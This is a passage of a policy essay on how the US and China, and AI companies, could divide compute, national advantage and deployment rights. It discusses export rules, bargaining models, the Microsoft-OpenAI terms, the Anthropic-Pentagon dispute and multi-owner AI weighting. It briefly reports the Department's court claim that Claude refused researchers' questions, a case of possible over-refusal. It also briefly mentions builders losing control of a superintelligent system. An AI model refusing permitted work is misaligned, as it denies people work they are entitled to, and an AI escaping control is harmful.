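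Holland & Knight explain that BIS counts separate sites as one if their operators link them to work as a single pooled resource. An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a large cluster over several buildings. The limit also covers chips already in place. A data centre that later starts to provide this much compute to Chinese companies must get permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

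The rule restricts frontier training more than it restricts running models. A company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unlinked data centres and use them to answer customers' requests, but it could not easily combine them to train one large model. BIS also exempted systems that only recommend products or content. The United States designed these distinctions to contain a rival, but they show that two sides could write a limit on training without restricting much of the ordinary use of AI.

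Beijing had threatened to retaliate, but both sides promised more cooperation on AI when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after BIS released the rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China could also apply pressure, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire that month. Beijing probably held back more because of the wider trade truce, and the damage that ending it would do to both economies, than because of any share of compute Washington had offered.

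### What a chip count leaves out

An agreement to divide chips by number could give the two sides very different amounts of computing power. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which US rules allow. That is five times the number of H200s held in Hong Kong, but each card is less powerful. A limit on total processing performance, like the one in the November rule, corrects for some of this difference, but it doesn't account for other things that make a chip useful, such as the Nvidia software that helps companies train models on the H200.

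Official figures can also omit chips. Huang told House committees in December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of export rules, according to a congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang did not specifically say they were Nvidia's, but sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each. If only one side has undeclared chips, dividing the declared chips equally leaves that side with more.

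Chips also need electricity. Suppose two countries each received 100,000 identical chips, but one built as fast as the United States and the other as slowly as Germany. The slower country would start using its chips about 18 months later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of construction times. By then, its rival might have newer chips. Rivals may therefore need to divide working capacity, including power and buildings, rather than chips alone.

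Better algorithms can give the side with fewer chips more effective compute. If A has 60 per cent of the chips and B has 40 per cent, but B's methods are eight months ahead on the trend that Egan reports, B needs half as much compute for the same result. B's 40 per cent then does as much as 80 per cent would with A's methods.

If both sides improve their algorithms at the same speed, an even split of compute stays even. But a fixed cap meant to keep one side below a particular capability becomes less effective, because the same number of chips can do more. If algorithms became eight times as efficient over two years, 750 chips could then do the work that took 6,000 at the start.

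## Dividing national advantage

Governments want compute largely because it can bring them wealth, status, a military lead and safety from foreign domination. Some of these advantages are much easier to share than others.

### What the parts are worth

A country is safe from domination if no rival can impose its will on it by force. Even a country with the weaker army can be safe in this sense, as long as it can still retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to give priority to nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would gain by attacking first.

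Both sides can also become richer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century. A century of growth at that rate makes incomes 2.7 times as high, and AI and robot workers could add much more. One country's growth need not make another poorer, although a government may still worry about how a richer rival will spend its money.

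Two rivals can't both hold a military lead, but they can agree on parity or let one side stay ahead up to a limit. The limit matters most to the weaker side, which would no longer be safe if the lead grew large enough to remove its ability to retaliate.

Status is positional too, but countries can compete for it by more than one measure. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, describes four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI throughout the economy, supplying it to the rest of the world, and staying politically stable as AI changes the economy. If the United States led on models and China on domestic use, each could tell its citizens that it was winning, though this would not satisfy a government that insisted on being first in everything.

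Suppose, with invented numbers, that two evenly matched governments each give safety 40 points, wealth 30, a military lead 20 and status 10. They could agree to keep each other safe, split the new wealth evenly and let neither get ahead. If wealth has a value curve with *k* = 0.5, half of it is worth 21 points, so each side gets 61 points even if parity in arms and status is worth nothing. A race in which the winner takes everything is worth 50 points to each, since each has an even chance of winning all 100. If safety and wealth keep the same proportions, the governments would prefer the race only if the military lead and status were together worth more than about 43 points, rather than 30.

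### Gains compared with a rival's

Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about how far such comparisons prevent cooperation. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), held that states care about how much their partners gain, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. If a deal brings a state *V* and its partner *W*, he put its value to the state at

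*V* − *r*(*W* − *V*),

where *r* is how much the state minds a gap (Grieco used a different letter). A deal that brings A 2 and B 3 is worth 2 − *r* to A. If *r* is above 2, A will turn it down, even though it would gain.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose a third country gets nothing from the same deal, and A compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 1.5. A falls 1 behind B but moves 2 ahead of the third country. The deal is now worth 2 + 0.5*r* to A, so A will accept it no matter how much it minds gaps. Snidal's argument is less reassuring for AI, because the United States and China mostly compare themselves with each other. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies pursuing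 frontier AI.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) models states that worry about a partner's larger gain only when the partner could use it to attack them. Whether it could depends on how destructive war would be. Cooperation can break down when the expected losses are low enough to make war a real option, but states can accept unequal gains when the losses would be too high. By this reasoning, anything that keeps nuclear deterrence strong also makes the wealth from AI easier to share.

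Grieco's formula can be combined with Powell's basic arithmetic for a prize that keeps its value when divided. If A gets a share *x*, B gets 1 − *x*, so A values the split at *x* − *r*(1 − 2*x*). After a fight, the winner holds 1 − *d* and the loser nothing, so A expects (1 − *d*)(*p*(1 + 2*r*) − *r*). A will therefore accept the split if

*x* > *p*(1 − *d*) + *rd*/(1 + 2*r*).

B's condition has the same form, and together they leave a bargaining range with a width of

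*d*/(1 + 2*r*).

With even odds and *d* = 0.2, the range of acceptable deals is 0.4 to 0.6 if the sides do not care about gaps, 0.47 to 0.53 if *r* is 1, and 0.48 to 0.52 if *r* is 2. Caring about gaps makes an acceptable deal harder to find, but still possible.

In a strictly relative contest, where each side cares only about its lead, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point because each side counts the other's losses from fighting as its own gains. But few governments would accept the loss of their own cities in exchange for the loss of an enemy's. Suppose A's lead can be anything from −1 to 1, and fighting causes each side a loss of *c*, in lives for example, that it minds regardless of the rival's losses. If A's chance of winning is *p*, a fight gives it an average lead of 2*p* − 1, so A would accept any lead above 2*p* − 1 − *c* and B would agree to any lead below 2*p* − 1 + *c*.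 With even odds and *c* = 0.2, both would rather settle than fight if A ended up anywhere from 0.2 behind to 0.2 ahead. Even when the prize is strictly relative, a bargaining range therefore remains if both sides dread the conflict itself, as long as small leads are possible and a lead's value is proportional to its size.

### A fifth for certain

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a deal that the United States and China could make before either builds superintelligence. Each would bind itself to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it built superintelligence first. They think both countries could accept because a guaranteed 20 per cent of later power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them.

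That is true only if the value curve's *k* is below 1. The table compares the two options for a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning. It also shows the smallest guarantee this state would accept and the largest its rival, with an 80 per cent chance, would give up. It assumes that the loser of a race gets nothing and that racing destroys nothing.

| *k* | Value of 20% for certain | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Smallest guarantee the weaker side would accept | Largest the stronger side would give up |
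|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 45% | 11% |

With *k* = 0.5, a wide range of splits would suit both sides. With *k* = 2, no split would suit both unless racing destroyed at least 44 per cent of the value. At that threshold, the weaker side would need a third of the total. It would accept a guaranteed 20 per cent only if racing destroyed at least 80 per cent of the value.

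MacAskill and Moorhouse have good evidence for a low *k* when the prize is money. The index of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A curve with *k* = 0.5 has an index of 0.5, but most people's index is above 1, and US federal cost-benefit guidelines assume 1.4. Someone with an index of 1.4 would accept a guaranteed 1.6 per cent of a fortune in place of a 20 per cent chance of getting 99 per cent of it and an 80 per cent chance of getting 1 per cent.

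Governments may not think about power the way households think about money. The argument works well for wealth, and for safety if the promise to respect sovereignty holds. It is weak for a military lead, because a country with a fifth of the world's military power has no lead over a rival that holds the rest.

Cooperation could also increase the total to be divided. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that states competing for resources might sabotage each other, so a smaller share of what they could build safely together may be worth more than a larger share of what a contest would leave. Even with *k* = 2, if cooperation makes the total 2.2 times as large, a guaranteed fifth of it is worth as much as a 20 per cent chance of getting everything without cooperation. This applies to wealth but not to status or a military lead, because doubling both countries' power leaves their relative positions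 unchanged.

They stress that the states must agree before they know who will win. If *k* is 0.5, a state with an even chance of winning would give up as much as 75 per cent of the total to avoid the gamble. With an 80 per cent chance, it would give up at most 36 per cent, and with a 95 per cent chance, at most 10 per cent. Once it has won, its only reason to give up anything is to avoid the consequences of breaking its promise.

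Uncertainty may not help if both sides are too confident. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and Beijing puts its own at 50 per cent, then with *k* = 0.5 they would demand 64 and 25 per cent, and a deal would still be possible. With *k* = 1 they would demand 80 and 50 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent, so no deal could satisfy both.

### Whether anyone could win everything

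A guaranteed fifth is attractive mainly because the loser of a race might otherwise get nothing. If the loser could expect to keep 30 per cent and the winner 70, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning and *k* = 0.5 would accept no less than about 37 per cent. The proposal therefore appeals most to states that believe the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but such an advantage would also make it easiest for the winner to break its promise.

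Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects superintelligence to give those who have it complete dominance over those who don't. For someone who believes this, second place is worth almost nothing and half a lead is not much better. That makes the value curve steep, and racing may look like the only option.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds the belief has reason not to race, even if it is correct. For superintelligence to be decisive, it would have to improve military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and defeat nuclear deterrence. But governments that expected this would see a rival's project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before the project was finished. A state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, it could keep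 a huge project secret, or its rivals thought they could win. The belief that motivates the race rules out the first condition, the size of the project makes secrecy unlikely, and rivals who expect to win make victory uncertain.

Even without an attack, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it if the builders lost control. If they kept control, a few people would have enough power to overturn a democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that hurrying makes a loss of control more likely, though they do not estimate how likely it is.

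They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race if the other does too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, a two-sided race 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4, however, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, which trust would not solve because each would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

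The case for mutual restraint depends on whether governments prefer it to winning alone. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence and deter an attack might prefer to win alone. It could understand the argument, believe that superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage, and still race. The argument is more persuasive to officials who take the dangers of a race as seriously as its rewards.

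Many experts doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find a country's nuclear forces or to block its missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

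Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) that the contest has no single finish line. If he is right, governments can gain or lose ground in several areas for many years, and a country behind in one area still has something worth keeping. This makes national advantage look easier to divide, but it also means that one settlement is unlikely to last, because relative strength will keep changing.

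Anthropic also thinks the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, but concludes that democracies must stay ahead throughout. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also argues that companies and governments in a close race will neglect safety, and that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends, though that does not make its reasons wrong.

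The point about close races agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a larger lead can take more care, but nobody in that model can attack the leader. Anthropic expects the lead to compound as AI helps build better AI, and predicts that overwhelming superiority would deter aggression. Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that a lead which seems likely to keep growing could provoke an attack before it becomes overwhelming. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether Beijing thinks the lead could ever threaten its nuclear deterrent.

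The two approaches also imply different timing for a deal. Anthropic wants democracies to establish their lead first and then negotiate on favourable terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best time is while the outcome is still uncertain, because the leader will offer less as it becomes surer of winning. Waiting would suit the United States if it could count on both winning and avoiding a war. But waiting would also leave China with less to gain from an agreement and more reason to act before the gap widened.

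### How a leader could show restraint

A country could keep its lead and still try to convince rivals that it would not use that lead to destroy or subjugate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest call such use "trampling". They think American restraint would also benefit the United States, because it too would suffer in a preventive war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

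One option is to make a promise that would be damaging to break, which political scientists call tying one's hands. The US president could publicly promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Breaking the promise would damage the country's credibility abroad and perhaps the president's support at home. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the voters gained from it, and other governments might have no way to punish a country that now dominated them.

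Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. Superintelligence might bring so much power and money that a penalty that seems large today would seem trivial later, so a government planning to trample others could make the promise, wait and then break it. Intentions can also change, because a later president may want different things and even the same one may become more aggressive when nobody can resist.

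They therefore also consider steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible, so that rivals would not have to trust American intentions. Their nearer-term ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and changing who in government can use the models and how. Some of the stronger mechanisms would need technology that does not exist yet.

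A promise of restraint can prevent a war even if a rival only partly believes it. Suppose a war would be 20 per cent as bad for the rival as being trampled, and would certainly prevent the trampling. The rival should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of Washington abusing that advantage is below 20 per cent. But suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get one if so. The overall chance of an American advantage is then 30 per cent, and the rival will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that Washington would abuse the advantage is below 67 per cent.

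The promise would also have to cover companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Limits on the Pentagon may not reassure Beijing if it believes the US government can use the companies' best models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on measures to make both countries safer, but not on how to divide the wealth from AI or who should lead in it. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

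ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' statements. Both governments say the purpose of their dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither passage promises the other country any income, technology or access to models. The White House calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese version calls it the AI Dialogue. Each government could use its own name at home, which is a small example of how rivals can both protect their status.

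The incident channel addresses the part of national advantage that both countries can have at once. If a malfunctioning American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack, and the United States would not lose its lead by giving one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would have to require major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

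A government cannot use the channel to prove that it is telling the truth. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either side could assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be on each end of the line.

Experts do not expect a broader division soon. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse see an uncertain outcome as a reason to make a deal, but uncertainty helps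 only if the two sides' estimates of their chances are compatible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, but that a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent described their unwritten understanding that humans must be involved in any major military action. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that competition for the lead would not affect this understanding, and that American companies still needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent was separating safety from the military lead. Both countries could accept a limit on autonomous weapons while competing in everything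 else. But without a written text or a way to check compliance, neither side can rely much on the other to observe the limit.

The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Trump said both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules. According to VOA, he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may therefore accept a few rules negotiated directly with Beijing but not an international body that could bind American companies.

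The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. It is unclear whether it took place or, if so, what it achieved. The chip dispute continued, and on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks could eventually make it easier for the US and China to exchange concessions across issues, such as tariff cuts for commitments on AI. Neither government has announced such an exchange. They have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and AsiaOne reports that the final decision was likely to wait for a meeting between Trump and Xi in mid-December.

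China has proposed sharing AI's benefits through a different forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing hoped to base in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

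The proposal could spread some of the wealth from AI to countries with little chance of building their own frontier models. It would also give China status as the host and new customers for its technology. The US government similarly wants to spread American AI abroad, so both governments could share AI's benefits with other countries while still competing for influence there.

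## Dividing deployment rights and control of a shared system

As Bessent describes it, the understanding between Trump and Xi limits one use of AI without settling which country has the better systems. Companies have gone much further in dividing the rights to use AI, with each other and with the US government.

### What deployment rights contain

An agreement on deployment can cover who may use a system and when, where it runs, what it does, who receives the income and who can veto a use. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, so two parties with their own chips can both run it. Other rights are scarcer, and some are valuable only because nobody else has them.

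| Part | Can two parties hold it in full at once? |
|---|---|
| Users | Yes, if neither has an exclusive right to serve them |
| Place | Yes, if each can run a copy in its own data centres |
| Purpose | Yes, if one party's use does not defeat the other's |
| Time | Yes, if each has a copy, but only one can go first or use a given chip at a given moment |
| Income | No, but they can split it in any proportion |
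| Veto | Yes, alongside another veto, but not alongside a right to deploy the same system for the same purpose |

If A can veto the use of a system in weapons and B has the right to deploy it in weapons, they cannot both exercise their rights when they disagree. They could divide weapons use more finely, so that A's veto covers only weapons that fire without human approval and B's right covers the rest. Otherwise, they need a third party to settle the disagreement.

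A developer's ability to enforce limits on what a model is used for often depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor requests and block some of them. Once it hands over a copy, it has to rely mostly on the contract.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft became the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. But OpenAI intended to license only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft's commercial rights would end at a time neither company could predict.

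The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to define when AGI would be reached. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves much open to dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could end Microsoft's access only after becoming able to pay it in full.

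In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also divided their rights more finely. Microsoft (2025) published the terms and changed them six months later.

| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
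| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's research methods | Until AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Selling access to models for use in other companies' software | Only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The 2025 terms contained several trades. Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI, and OpenAI could release some open-weight models and serve US national security customers through any cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

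A declaration of AGI could no longer take the models away from Microsoft, but it would still have ended the revenue payments. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

Microsoft and OpenAI first clashed over which cloud could host OpenAI's services. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud service became the exclusive outside provider of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. A joint statement by OpenAI and Microsoft said that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was still the only one for "stateless" requests, which a model handles without keeping a record of earlier ones. This included requests made through a partnership with Amazon. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft was considering suing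 both companies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026).

Microsoft did not sue, and the April terms let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. In return, Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft seems to have approved what was already happening.

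Microsoft and OpenAI settled by dropping the two distinctions they had most reason to fight over: which cloud could run a product and when AGI had arrived. Microsoft's payments now resemble a guaranteed share, because it receives them no matter who builds AGI first, even while it competes with OpenAI.

The payments may also slightly reduce competition between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. If that is right, and ignoring costs and Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, when a customer spends $100 with OpenAI, OpenAI keeps $80 and Microsoft gets $20. If the customer moves to Microsoft, Microsoft gets $100 and OpenAI gets nothing. Each company therefore gains $80 by winning the customer, instead of the $100 it would gain without the payments. In the standard contest model, each would then spend $20 to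 win the customer instead of $25. This effect ends once the payments reach the cap.

Open conflict between Microsoft and OpenAI seems to have fallen. In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole previous financial year. But the two companies still compete for the same customers, and OpenAI's growing need for computing may have helped their relationship as much as the new terms did.

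### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over what the military could use Anthropic's Claude models for. The department used them for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and other work. But Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, the department insisted that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he said that as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude.

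The two sides seemed to have little left to divide. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable to control them, and offered to help the department make them more reliable. An exception that expired once the models passed agreed tests might have satisfied both sides on weapons. His objection to surveillance was harder to meet. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

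The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the exceptions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. After the talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

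The two sides may have fought over so little because a veto gives its holder power beyond the uses it covers if the holder also decides where it applies. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Common Dreams said the department would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it wanted no role in such decisions and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. But someone still has to decide whether a particular operation falls within an exception.

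The Department of War told a court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

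The two sides also describe the exceptions differently. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider range of uses than the two Amodei listed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the CNBC interview, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

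### OpenAI's contract with the same department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI kept control over other parts of the deployment. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates the software that checks requests, and its own security-cleared staff are involved.

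The contract's limit on where a model can run also partly limits what it can be used for. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. This argument is weaker for a weapon with a reliable data link to the cloud.

OpenAI's surveillance terms partly meet Amodei's concern about purchased data. An addition on 2 March bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal information the government has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. This suggests the department was willing to accept some limits on surveillance, at least from a company that had agreed to the phrase "all lawful purposes".

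The Decoder notes that the contract still leaves room for dispute. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, but the department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the "applicable law" it also mentions. It also does not specify what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a use that the department considers lawful.

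OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the government and AI companies. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's deal with the department may have had the opposite effect, because the department loses less by excluding Anthropic when it has another supplier. One developer's refusal prevents a use only if every other capable developer also refuses.

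The conflict between Anthropic and the department did not ease. In August 2026, a federal court in California struck down one of the two designations as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court found the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The two courts therefore disagreed about whether the dispute was mainly about deployment rights.

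The surviving designation could also cause contract violations and disruption for federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 18 November, the administration urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

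### Models that find security flaws

The department treats one of Anthropic's models separately. In May 2026, Michael told CNBC that Mythos, which is especially good at finding and fixing security flaws, was a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker. Officials could therefore consider the company a risk to military supplies while taking a special interest in one of its products.

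Developers can divide access to a model that can find software flaws by user and time. If they give it first to people who maintain important software, those people can fix flaws before attackers find them. Everyone else might get the model later, or get a version that refuses dangerous requests. The head start protects the first users only while attackers lack an equally good model, so they cannot share it with everyone.

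A head start may also be short. Epoch AI found that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tests. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model will give defenders roughly that long before anyone can download a similar one.

Restricted access could reduce crime but worsen relations between states. A government without access to the model cannot be sure that a rival's agencies are using it only for defence, because those agencies can exploit a flaw as easily as report it. Michael's remark is not evidence that restrictions reduced either kind of conflict. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over other uses continued for months after the remark.

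### One system with several owners

If several owners want a single system to act for all of them, rather than separate copies, they have to agree on how it should choose when their interests conflict. One approach is to give each owner's interests a weight and have the system maximise the weighted total. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the owners have the same beliefs, this is efficient, meaning that no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off.

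Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that giving each owner's goals a fixed weight is generally not efficient if the owners' beliefs differ. An efficient system must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs, and give more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predicted what happened.

Suppose A's weight is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*. Something then happens that A had given a probability of *p* and B a probability of *q*. A's new weight is

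*w*′ = *wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*).

If the weights start equal and A gave the event a probability of 0.9 while B gave it 0.1, A's weight rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9, when the event happens, and B's falls to 0.1. If a second event happens that A also gave 0.9 and B gave 0.1, A's weight rises to about 0.99. If instead A gave the second event 0.1 and B gave it 0.9, the weights become equal again. Small disagreements can also add up. If A gives each of ten events a probability of 0.6, B gives each 0.4, and all ten happen, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

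Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

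A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If it gives each person between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, it will cut the cake in half whatever its colour. If it gives either person more than two-thirds, it will always give that person the whole cake. If the weights are updated instead, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20.

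The bet is worthwhile only if both people are confident. If each were only 60 per cent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, which is less than the value of half the cake. The robot would reach the same answer, because a weight of 0.6 is too low for it to give everything to one person.

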